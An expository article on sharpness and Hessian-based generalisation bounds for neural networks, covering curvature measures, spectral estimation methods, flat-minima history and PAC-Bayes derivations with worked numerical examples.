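# Sharpness and Hessian-based generalisation bounds for trained neural networks

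## Generalisation gaps, the Hessian and ways of measuring sharpness

Training a neural network means adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, to fit a set of examples, but the people who use the network care about how well it does on new examples. Statistical learning theorists try to prove upper bounds on the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on the training examples and on new ones, using quantities available once training ends. One candidate is sharpness, which measures how much the training loss rises when the weights are disturbed. It is usually defined using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that networks in flat parts of the loss surface generalise better than those in sharp parts.

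### Training loss, population loss and bounds

Suppose that $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ come independently from one unknown distribution $D$. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction; it may be the error rate (1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise) or the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For weights $w$, the training loss and the population loss are

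$$L_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f_w(x_i),y_i),\qquad L_D(w)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(f_w(x),y).$$

The generalisation gap is $L_D(w)-L_S(w)$. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the same definitions with the error rate as the loss, but takes the absolute value of the difference. Experimenters cannot compute the population loss $L_D(w)$ because they don't know the distribution $D$, so they estimate it on test data held back from training.

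A generalisation bound does without test data. The simplest one concerns a network whose weights someone fixed before drawing the examples. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_D(w)\le L_S(w)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for the error rate. With $n = 50{,}000$, the size of the training set in the image collection CIFAR-10, and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root comes to about 0.005. The probability refers to the draw of the training set: at most one training set in twenty, of that size, would break the inequality.

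The inequality is no longer guaranteed after training, because the weights then depend on the data. The classical remedy is to make it hold for every possible setting of the weights at once. If there are $M$ settings, $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(M/\delta)$. A network with 1,649,402 weights of 32 bits each has $2^{32\times 1{,}649{,}402}$ settings, and the square root grows to about 19. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 19 gives no information and is called vacuous. A bound of 0.95 on a ten-class problem is not formally vacuous, but random guessing does better. More refined measures of a network class's capacity replace $\ln M$ with something smaller. They still grow with the number of weights, and Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the resulting bounds are also vacuous for modern networks.

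*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed by experiment that a cleverer count would not fix the approach. The network just described, a small version of the Inception image classifier, was trained on CIFAR-10 twice without regularisation, once with the true labels and once with random ones. It reached 100% training accuracy both times, but its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78%, about chance, with the random ones. On ImageNet, a larger Inception model fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

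A bound that depends only on the architecture and on $n$, and that holds for every distribution, must also hold for the random labels, where the gap is about 0.90. Such a bound therefore cannot be below about 0.90 for the true labels either, although the real gap there is 0.14. Zhang and colleagues also show that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels to any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions. It uses $d$ weights to project the points onto a line, $n$ thresholds to separate them there, and $n$ output weights to set the values one after another. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, this takes about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

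The two Inception runs used the same architecture, optimiser and sample size, so a bound that distinguishes them must depend on the data or on the particular weights that training found. Sharpness is a property of those weights, as are the norms and margins used in rival bounds. Sterkenburg and colleagues warn that recent explanations often call some property of an individual solution "simplicity" and use the word in place of a theorem. The same warning applies to flatness unless a proof connects it to the generalisation gap. The main attempts at such a proof are PAC-Bayes arguments, which bound the average loss of randomly perturbed weights.

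### The Hessian of a two-weight network

With $P$ weights, the Hessian $H$ is the $P\times P$ matrix with entries $H_{jk}=\partial^2 L_S/\partial w_j\,\partial w_k$. It governs the second-order approximation of the loss near $w$:

$$L_S(w+v)\approx L_S(w)+\nabla L_S(w)^\top v+\tfrac12\,v^\top H v.$$

At a minimum the gradient $\nabla L_S$ is zero and only the last term remains.

Consider a network with two weights that multiplies its input first by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. Give it one training example, with input 1 and target 1, and half the squared error as the loss: $L=\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. At $w=(1,1)$ the loss is zero and

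$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of $H$ are the directions in which curvature acts independently, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. The full list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. Here the eigenvalue is 2 in the direction where both weights increase equally, and 0 in the direction where one increases as the other decreases by the same amount. A step of length 0.1 in the first direction raises the loss by roughly $\tfrac12\cdot 2\cdot 0.01=0.01$, and a step of the same length in the second hardly changes it. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}=2$, is the greatest curvature in any direction. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues and is also 2 here. Dividing it by the number of weights gives the average curvature over random directions.

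*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) summarises a decade of measurements showing that the Hessians of real networks have a few large outlier eigenvalues and a broad bulk near zero. Classifiers have roughly as many outliers as classes, which *Dissecting Hessian* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) attributes to the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs.

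### The Gauss-Newton decomposition and negative curvature

Part of the reason for this shape lies in how the Hessian is built. Let $f_k(x)$ be the score that the network gives to class $k$ out of $c$ classes, $p_i$ the vector of predicted probabilities on example $i$, and $y_i$ the label as a vector with a single 1. Let $J_i$ be the Jacobian, the $c\times P$ matrix of first derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. Differentiating the cross-entropy twice gives

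$$H=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top\big)J_i}_{G}\;+\;\frac1n\sum_i\sum_{k}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})\,\nabla^2_w f_k(x_i).$$

The first term, $G$, is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* that it is the exact Hessian of the cross-entropy if one replaces the network by its linear approximation at the current weights. The matrix in the middle is the covariance matrix of a label drawn with probabilities $p_i$, so $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. The middle matrix also has rank at most $c-1$, which limits the rank of $G$ to $n(c-1)$, or 450,000 for CIFAR-10. So in the small Inception network, at least 1.2 million of the 1.65 million eigenvalues of $G$ are exactly zero, regardless of how the network is trained.

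Negative eigenvalues can come only from the second term, which weights the curvature of the network's outputs by its prediction errors. At $w=(1.1,1.1)$, for example, the two-weight network outputs 1.21, above its target of 1. The Gauss-Newton eigenvalues are 2.42 and 0, the second term contributes $+0.21$ and $-0.21$, and the Hessian's eigenvalues are therefore 2.63 and $-0.21$. Increasing one weight and decreasing the other by the same small amount brings their product closer to 1, so the loss falls in that direction.

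An exact local minimum cannot have a negative eigenvalue, but trained networks are seldom at one, so proofs that assume a local minimum may not apply to them. With squared error, the residual term fades as the errors vanish, while $G$ does not. With cross-entropy, when the network gives probability $1-\epsilon$ to the correct class, the prediction error and the middle matrix of $G$ are both of order $\epsilon$. A better fit therefore shrinks both terms, and the residual need not become negligible beside $G$. In language models the errors never vanish, because the next word of a text is uncertain. Negative eigenvalues also cancel positive ones in the trace, so Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, endorse the trace as an indicator of sharpness only where the Hessian is positive definite.

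### Average or worst case, infinitesimal or finite

"Sharpness" refers to several quantities, and much disagreement in the literature comes from substituting one for another. They differ in whether the perturbation of the weights is random or worst-case, and whether its size is finite or infinitesimal.

| | Infinitesimal | Finite-scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case | $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ | $\mathbb{E}_{v\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,L_S(w+v)-L_S(w)$ |
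| Worst-case | $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ | $\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho} L_S(w+v)-L_S(w)$ |

When small Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is added to every weight, average-case sharpness, the mean rise in loss, is about $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. This holds even away from a minimum, because the gradient term averages to zero. Worst-case sharpness, the largest rise in loss from a perturbation of small length $\rho$, is about $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, but only where the gradient is zero. Elsewhere the gradient term dominates at small $\rho$, so worst-case sharpness measures the gradient instead of the curvature.

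Average-case and worst-case sharpness can rank two networks in opposite orders. For example, a network with a million weights whose Hessian has one eigenvalue of 10 and the rest zero has trace 10. A network of the same size with every eigenvalue equal to 0.001 has trace 1,000, but its top eigenvalue is ten thousand times smaller. The size of the perturbation also matters. In the two-weight example, a step of length 1 along the steep diagonal raises the loss by 1.83, while the Hessian predicts 1.00. Along the flat diagonal, the loss rises by 0.125, while the Hessian predicts zero. PAC-Bayes arguments use noise of a definite size, so they deal directly with the average rise in loss at that size, which the Hessian approximates. The accuracy of this approximation has to be checked case by case. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports one such check on Pythia-14m,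 a language model with 14 million weights, where a perturbation-based estimate closely followed the true top eigenvalue throughout pretraining.

All four quantities also depend on the scale of the weights, which some networks can change without changing any output.

### Measuring curvature without the matrix

The Hessian of the small Inception network has 2.7 trillion entries, so no one writes it down. What makes the subject practicable is that the product $Hv$, for any one vector $v$, costs only a few gradient computations. Automatic differentiation can deliver it exactly. A cruder route takes the gradient at two nearby points:

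$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L_S(w+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L_S(w-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Hutchinson's estimator uses such products to estimate the trace. It takes a random vector $v$ whose entries are independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and computes $v^\top Hv$. The cross terms $H_{jk}v_jv_k$ with $j\neq k$ average to zero, and each diagonal term equals $H_{jj}$ because $v_j^2=1$, so the expected value is $\mathrm{tr}(H)$. In the two-weight example, $v^\top Hv=(v_1+v_2)^2$, which is 4 half the time and 0 half the time, with average 2. In practice, the estimate is an average over many draws of $v$.

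Lanczos iteration estimates the eigenvalues of $H$ from those of a smaller matrix. It starts with a random unit vector. At each step, it multiplies the latest vector by $H$, removes the components along all the vectors so far, and rescales the result to unit length. After $m$ steps, projecting $H$ onto these vectors gives the smaller matrix, which is $m\times m$ and tridiagonal. The estimates of the extreme eigenvalues converge first. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature also uses the smaller matrix's eigenvectors to estimate what share of the whole spectrum of $H$ lies near each value.

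Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, extended this analysis to OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. They adapted the two-gradient formula to models whose weights are split across many processors, so that each Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as two ordinary gradient passes. Rounding error swamps the difference between the gradients if the step $\varepsilon$ is too small, and the formula averages the curvature over a neighbourhood if $\varepsilon$ is too large. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, they saw clear outliers for $\varepsilon$ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, but none at $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-2}$. The spectrum of the 120-billion-parameter model contains very large negative eigenvalues. They computed it from ten Lanczos steps on text sequences of 64 tokens, with no correction for lost orthogonality.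 They do not know what data the model saw in training, and they call the plot "only indicative". It seems safe to conclude little more than that the computation is feasible and that strong negative curvature is present on that text.

Many methods simplify the Hessian by ignoring interactions between layers. On the language model Qwen-0.6B, Granziol and Juarev also compared full Hessian products with products that omit these interactions, and found a relative error of 0.94 and a cosine similarity of 0.31. A bound that uses each layer's curvature separately may therefore rely on a matrix quite different from the full Hessian.

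Meterez and colleagues trained a language model of 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens and ran 1,200 Lanczos steps, storing every vector. This took about 750 gigabytes per checkpoint and let them resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest. They argue that earlier runs on bigger models, which used 10 to 20 steps, give little information about the small eigenvalues. At small and medium batch sizes, the spectrum splits into a long tail and a head about as large as the vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, which fits the older rule of one outlier per class. In the tail of $G$, eigenvalues fall almost exactly in inverse proportion to their rank. With decay this slow, each further tenfold range of ranks adds about as much to the trace as the one before, so the top eigenvalue alone is a poor guide to the trace. The Hessian and $G$ agree well among the largest eigenvalues,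 but the Hessian still has negative eigenvalues at the end of training. After rescaling by the step sizes that the Adam optimiser assigns to individual weights, the negative eigenvalues are as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and larger at 1,024.

Exact Hessian-vector products remain hard to use in ordinary language-model training, partly because fast attention code often doesn't support second derivatives. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) avoid them by finding the smallest learning rate $\eta_c$ at which the next update would raise the loss, and they define critical sharpness as $2/\eta_c$. The measure takes only five or six forward passes, and they applied it to OLMo-2 models of up to 7 billion parameters. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness equals an average of the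 Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how strongly the gradient points along each eigenvector, so it never exceeds $\lambda_{\max}$. It therefore measures curvature at a finite scale along a single direction, which is useful for following training but further from the quantities in generalisation bounds. None of these three papers tests whether its curvature measurements predict a generalisation gap.

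### Where the idea came from

The case for flat minima began as an argument about description length. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a conference paper later expanded into *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber asked how precisely a network's weights must be specified to keep its training error below a tolerable level. They considered the largest box around a solution, with edges parallel to the weight axes, inside which the error stays tolerable. If the box extends $\Delta w_j$ on either side of weight $j$, describing the weights takes $-\sum_j\log_2\Delta w_j$ bits, up to a constant, so doubling the tolerance on one weight saves one bit. A flat minimum has a large box and therefore a short description, and according to the principle of minimum description length, models with short descriptions generalise better.

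The counting bound shows why the number of bits used to describe a network should matter. At 32 bits per weight, the formula gave a bound of 19 for the small Inception network. It would give 0.1 if about 1,400 bits sufficed for the whole network, in a code fixed before seeing the data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not prove such a bound for their boxes, but relied on the description-length principle and on two assumptions about how solutions for the training data relate to solutions for the true task. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) proves a related guarantee for a network drawn at random with a preference for low training error. The guarantee improves when networks with similar or lower error fill a large volume.

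Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also built a training algorithm that penalises description length. They tested it on a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where the lowest possible error rate is 9.27%. Its error rate was within 0.25 percentage points of that minimum in all ten runs, while ordinary training was 1.10 to 1.37 points above it. But the algorithm also switched off nearly all the hidden units, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from flatness and how much from the smaller network.

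Interest revived with Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. Practitioners knew that computing each update from a larger batch of examples tended to hurt test accuracy. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set, and measured a worst-case, finite-scale sharpness:

$$\phi=100\times\frac{\max_{v}L_S(w+v)-L_S(w)}{1+L_S(w)},\qquad |v_j|\le\varepsilon(|w_j|+1).$$

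The results for $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
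| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Keskar and colleagues use "generalization gap" for the difference in test accuracy between the two batch sizes. Training accuracy was above 98% throughout, so this is close to a difference between two generalisation gaps in the usual sense. In every row the large batch gives a sharper solution and lower test accuracy, but larger increases in sharpness do not always come with larger drops in accuracy. On MNIST sharpness rises 167-fold and accuracy drops by 0.2 points, whereas for the shallow network on CIFAR-100 sharpness rises ninefold and accuracy drops by 3.1 points. The loss surface around the sharp solutions was mostly flat, with steep rises confined to a small subspace, perhaps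 5% of the dimensions.

Keskar and colleagues attributed the worse test results of large-batch runs to sharp minima. Their design does not establish this, because changing the batch size also changed many other things, including the number of updates per pass through the data. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) closed the gap in test accuracy by giving large-batch runs more updates.

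## How a PAC-Bayes argument turns curvature into a bound

Extending Hoeffding's inequality to trained networks by counting every possible setting of the weights gives a vacuous bound. David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes inequality in 1998 (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). These inequalities instead apply to a network drawn at random from a distribution, and they depend on how much that distribution differs from one chosen before seeing the data. Curvature matters because a network in a flat region still works after a good deal of random noise is added to its weights, so the distribution around it can be broad.

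### The linear PAC-Bayes inequality

The prior $\pi$ is a distribution over weights that does not depend on the training data. The posterior $Q$ is a second distribution, which may depend on the data in any way. Despite the names, neither has to come from Bayes' rule. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\,\ln\frac{Q(w)}{\pi(w)}.$$

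It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as $Q$ concentrates on weights that were improbable under $\pi$. Take a loss with values between 0 and 1, and choose a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 in advance. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}L_D(w)\;\le\;\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}L_S(w)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2\beta(1-\beta)\,n}.$$

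The proof is short, and for $\beta=1/2$ it goes as follows. If a loss $X$ in $[0,1]$ has mean $p$, the average of $e^{-X}$ is at most $e^{-p/2}$. Multiplying over $n$ independent examples gives, for any fixed $w$,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,e^{\,n(L_D(w)/2-L_S(w))}\le 1.$$

The same holds on average over weights drawn from $\pi$, because $\pi$ does not depend on the training set $S$. By Markov's inequality, that average over $\pi$ exceeds $1/\delta$ for at most a fraction $\delta$ of training sets. To move from the prior $\pi$ to the posterior $Q$, we use the inequality $\mathbb{E}_Q\,g\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)+\ln\mathbb{E}_\pi e^{g}$, which holds for any function $g$ of the weights. Setting $g=n(L_D/2-L_S)$ and multiplying by $2/n$ gives the bound.

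The counting argument is a special case of the PAC-Bayes bound. If the prior gives equal probability to $M$ settings and the posterior puts all its probability on the trained one, the KL divergence is $\ln M$. With a Gaussian prior, a posterior concentrated on a single point has infinite KL divergence, so the posterior must have some width for the bound to be finite.

### Distance, trace and the best noise level

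Let $w_0$ be the initial weights, drawn at random before training, and $w$ the trained ones, at distance $R=\lVert w-w_0\rVert$. Take Gaussians of the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, with the prior centred on $w_0$ and the posterior on $w$. The terms that depend on the number of weights cancel, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)=\frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

More noise therefore makes the KL divergence smaller, but it also raises the training loss. To second order the average rise is $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the average-case sharpness of the previous section. With $\beta=1/2$ the two parts combine to

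$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}L_D\;\lesssim\;2L_S(w)+\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)+\frac{R^2}{\sigma^2 n}+\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The sign $\lesssim$ marks the use of the Taylor approximation. The sum of the second and third terms is smallest when they are equal, at $\sigma^2=R/\sqrt{n\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}$, where they add up to

$$2R\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{n}}.$$

Suppose $R=10$, the trace is 100 and $n=50{,}000$. The best standard deviation of the noise is then about 0.067, and the expression comes to 0.89, which makes the bound nearly useless. Reducing the trace to 1 lowers the expression to 0.09, which makes the bound informative. The confidence term adds only 0.0001 at $\delta=0.05$.

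The constants depend on the choice of $\beta$ and the version of the inequality. Setting $\beta=2/3$ lowers the 0.89 to 0.82 and reduces the factor in front of the training loss from 2 to 1.5. Another common version has no such factor and puts the KL divergence under a square root, as roughly $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2n}$. Optimising the noise in that version gives 0.55 for a trace of 100 and 0.12 for a trace of 1. This is better for the sharp network and worse for the flat one, because the bound in this version grows with the cube root of the trace.

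*Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and Ju, 2023) applies a linear PAC-Bayes inequality to fine-tuning, where the pretrained weights can serve as the centre of the prior. This case is favourable because fine-tuning may move the weights only a short distance. The bound has the same form, a constant times $\sqrt{\alpha r^2/n}$, where $r$ is the radius of the region that contains the fine-tuned weights. But $\alpha$ is the largest Hessian trace over all weights in that region and over the whole data distribution, so it can be large even when the trace at the trained weights is small.

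### Noise that differs by direction

Using the same noise scale $\sigma$ in every direction can make the bound looser than necessary. A network may tolerate very little noise along a few steep directions and far more along the rest, so a single $\sigma$ has to be a compromise. Since the inequality holds for every posterior simultaneously, the noise can be chosen using the Hessian, with less in directions of high curvature and more in directions of low curvature.

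Keep a prior of variance $s^2$ in all directions, and let the posterior have variance $\sigma_i^2$ along the $i$-th eigenvector of $H$, whose eigenvalue is $h_i$. With $\beta=1/2$ the quantity to minimise is the training loss under noise plus the KL divergence divided by $n$. Multiplied by $n$, the contribution of direction $i$, apart from the distance between the centres, is

$$\underbrace{\frac n2\,h_i\sigma_i^2}_{\text{rise in loss}}+\underbrace{\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_i^2}{s^2}-1-\ln\frac{\sigma_i^2}{s^2}\right)}_{\text{KL divergence}}.$$

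Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma_i^2=s^2/(1+ns^2h_i)$. A flat direction keeps the full variance of the prior, and a steep one gets about $1/(nh_i)$. Substituting this back leaves $\tfrac12\ln(1+ns^2h_i)$, and the bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}L_D\;\lesssim\;2L_S(w)+\frac1n\sum_i\ln(1+ns^2h_i)+\frac{R^2}{ns^2}+\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The sum equals $\log\det(I+ns^2H)$. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) derives the same posterior and penalty, and concludes that the largest Hessian eigenvalue alone does not capture flatness.

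The trace and the log-determinant can give very different results. The table uses $n=50{,}000$, $R=10$ and $s^2=0.01$, so the distance term $R^2/(ns^2)$ is 0.20 in every row. Eigenvalues not listed are zero.

| Eigenvalues of $H$ | Trace | Equal noise: $2R\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(H)/n}$ | Log-determinant term | Log-determinant plus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 10 | 100 | 0.89 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
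| 100,000 of 0.001 | 100 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| Ten of 100 | 1,000 | 2.83 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| $10/i$ for $i$ up to 1.5 million | 148 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The first two spectra have the same trace, but their log-determinant terms differ by a factor of almost 500. The second and third come out in opposite orders. By trace, the network with ten eigenvalues of 100 is ten times as sharp as the one with 100,000 tiny eigenvalues, yet its log-determinant term is hundreds of times smaller. Making a steep direction ten times steeper adds only $\ln 10\approx2.3$ to the sum, while each of the 100,000 slightly curved directions adds 0.4. Because the logarithm is concave, an even spread of curvature is the worst case for a given trace. (The 1.01 in the second row exceeds 0.89 only because $s^2=0.01$ is not the best choice there; $s^2=0.005$ gives 0.85.)

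When $ns^2h_i$ is much smaller than 1 in every direction, $\ln(1+ns^2h_i)\approx ns^2h_i$ and the term reduces to $s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, so the trace is the right summary of weak curvature. In the example, this approximation stops being accurate around $h_i=1/(ns^2)=0.002$.

The last row is the most realistic because its eigenvalues decay in inverse proportion to their rank, as Meterez and colleagues found in the tail of a language model's Gauss-Newton matrix. The ten largest eigenvalues contribute 0.0014 of the 0.67, and the tail contributes the rest. If real spectra look like this, we learn very little about the bound by measuring $\lambda_{\max}$ or a few dozen outliers.

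The formula also repairs the old description-length argument by connecting the count of bits to test error through an inequality instead of a general principle. The quantity $\tfrac12\ln(1+ns^2h_i)$ equals $\ln(s/\sigma_i)$, the logarithm of the ratio of the prior's width to the posterior's. This is Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's count of bits, with Gaussian widths in place of box edges and eigenvectors in place of weight axes. By this count, the first spectrum takes about 61 bits and the second about 29,000.

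### Why sharpness needs a weight scale

All these expressions combine curvature with a length. If the noise is equal in every direction, a network with trace 1 at distance 100 from its starting point gets the same value, 0.89, as a network with trace 100 at distance 10. Sharpness alone therefore does not give a generalisation bound.

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) made this point against Keskar and colleagues' measure. The paper centred the prior at zero, which replaces $R$ with the norm $\lVert w\rVert$, and wrote the bound as the sum of the training loss, the expected sharpness and a term that grows with $\lVert w\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. In a ReLU network without biases (a ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise), doubling all the weights leaves every predicted class the same, and the network then tolerates noise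 twice as large. At a fixed noise level it therefore looks flatter, although its predictions are no better. The bound accounts for this rescaling because doubling both $\lVert w\rVert$ and $\sigma$ leaves $\lVert w\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ unchanged.

They also tested the measures on a VGG-type convolutional network trained on parts of CIFAR-10 with true or random labels. A useful measure should be higher for the random labels. Worst-case sharpness was higher for them at the larger sizes tested, but lower at the smaller ones. Neyshabur and colleagues then varied the noise level and plotted expected sharpness against the KL term. At the same expected sharpness, such as 0.05, the networks trained on random labels had a larger norm.

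In another experiment, Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus growing numbers of randomly labelled ones. Every network fitted the 10,000 perfectly, but test error rose as more random labels were added. Sharpness alone again did poorly, and sharpness combined with the norm did better. The combination failed in a third test, on two-layer networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Thirty-two hidden units were enough to fit the training data, and test error kept falling as the networks grew, but the combined measure stopped falling at 128 units. Combining sharpness with the norm therefore fixes the most obvious defect but doesn't explain why larger networks generalise better. The researchers compared curves by eye and did not compute the bound, which they thought combined the two terms in a loose way.

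### From the calculation to a theorem

Several steps above are approximations or break a condition of the inequality. The choice of variance is the easiest to repair. The best $\sigma^2$ depends on the trace and the distance, which are unknown before training, but the prior must be fixed by then. The standard remedy is to list candidate variances in advance, say 40 of them, each twice the last, and apply the inequality to each with $\delta/40$ in place of $\delta$. This adds $2\ln(40)/n$, about 0.00015 for 50,000 examples. The nearest candidate is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the best variance, which raises the curvature and distance terms by at most 6%. The same method works for $s^2$. The directions of the noise don't need it, because they belong to the posterior.

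Balsubramani notes that a prior covariance proportional to the inverse Hessian would remove the penalty for an uneven spectrum, but that one must then fit the prior on separate data or account for its dependence on the training set. Numerically optimised bounds often use priors whose shape depends on the data.

The loss must also lie between 0 and 1 for the inequality to apply, and it must have useful second derivatives for the Taylor expansion. The error rate's derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the cross-entropy has no upper limit. One option is to use 1 minus the probability of the correct class, which is smooth if the network is. A wrong prediction gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the error rate is at most twice this loss. The bound must then use the Hessian of this loss, which is not the Hessian that most experimenters measure.

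The Taylor remainder is harder to dismiss. Zhang, Li and Ju checked the approximation on fine-tuned networks by averaging the rise in loss over 100 draws of Gaussian noise, and found that $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H)$ was within 3% of that average. They had to choose a different range of noise for each architecture, because the weights differ in scale. Their result supports the approximation for small noise, but the optimal noise need not be small. In the first example the standard deviation was 0.067 per weight. In a network the size of the small Inception, with 1.65 million weights, that gives a noise vector of length about 86, more than eight times the distance from the initial to the trained weights. The direction-dependent version is more vulnerable to this error, because it uses the full variance of the prior in every direction that looks flat at the solution. The loss can still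 rise further out along a direction with zero curvature at one point, as it does along the flat diagonal of the two-weight network.

Bounding the rise in loss directly avoids the expansion. Neyshabur and colleagues prove such a bound for ReLU networks under three conditions: successive layers do not nearly cancel each other, small disturbances switch few units on or off, and no unit has unusually large incoming weights. Under these conditions, the bound does not depend exponentially on depth. They found that a ten-layer network trained on MNIST satisfied the conditions with moderate constants.

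Negative eigenvalues can leave the formulas without a valid solution. If the trace is negative, the formula for the best $\sigma$ takes the square root of a negative number. In the log-determinant, an eigenvalue below $-1/(ns^2)$, or $-0.002$ in the example, leaves no optimal variance, because on the quadratic model more noise in that direction lowers the loss without limit. Negative eigenvalues are common. Tan and Huang (2025) report in *Information-Theoretic Perspectives on Optimizers* that at the end of training on CIFAR-10, 98% of the parameter blocks of a ResNet18 trained with stochastic gradient descent had a positive Hessian, but only 54% of the blocks of a vision transformer did. With Adam, the transformer's share was 42%.

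Within the quadratic model, we can safely replace every negative eigenvalue with zero. This can only overstate the rise in loss, and the replaced eigenvalues add nothing to the sum because $\ln(1+0)=0$. The same replacement fails for the simpler measure $\ln\det H$, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Researchers who use this measure replace negative eigenvalues with a small positive floor, and the choice of floor can determine the result. Balsubramani computed 512 approximate eigenvalues for a trained ResNet-20, and 178 of them needed the floor, enough to dominate the log-determinant.

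Tan and Huang also give a PAC-Bayes bound for a posterior shaped by the Hessian, in which the trace and the unevenness of its spectrum enter separately. The bound should not count as a proof that flatness helps, because it assumes that the average training loss under the posterior is close to the population loss at the solution, which is nearly what needs to be proved. The bound also grows as the spectrum becomes less even, whereas the log-determinant shrinks when the trace is held fixed. The dependence on unevenness therefore comes from a loose step in the derivation.

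Balsubramani then compared a Hessian-based bound with the measured spectra of Wide-ResNet-28-2, an image classifier with 1.47 million weights, at the end of 12 training runs on CIFAR-10. Instead of the optimal posterior, the bound uses one with covariance $(\alpha TH)^{-1}$ after $T$ training steps of size $\alpha$. This covariance leaves out the prior's contribution, so the posterior becomes far wider than the prior in nearly flat directions, which greatly increases the KL divergence. A single direction in which the posterior variance is 1,000 times the prior's adds 496. Balsubramani showed that the bound is vacuous for this network unless the arithmetic mean of the inverse eigenvalues is less than 1.15 times their geometric mean, which would require almost equal curvature in all 1.47 million directions. This result does not carry over to the optimal posterior, for which flat directions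 add nothing to the KL divergence.

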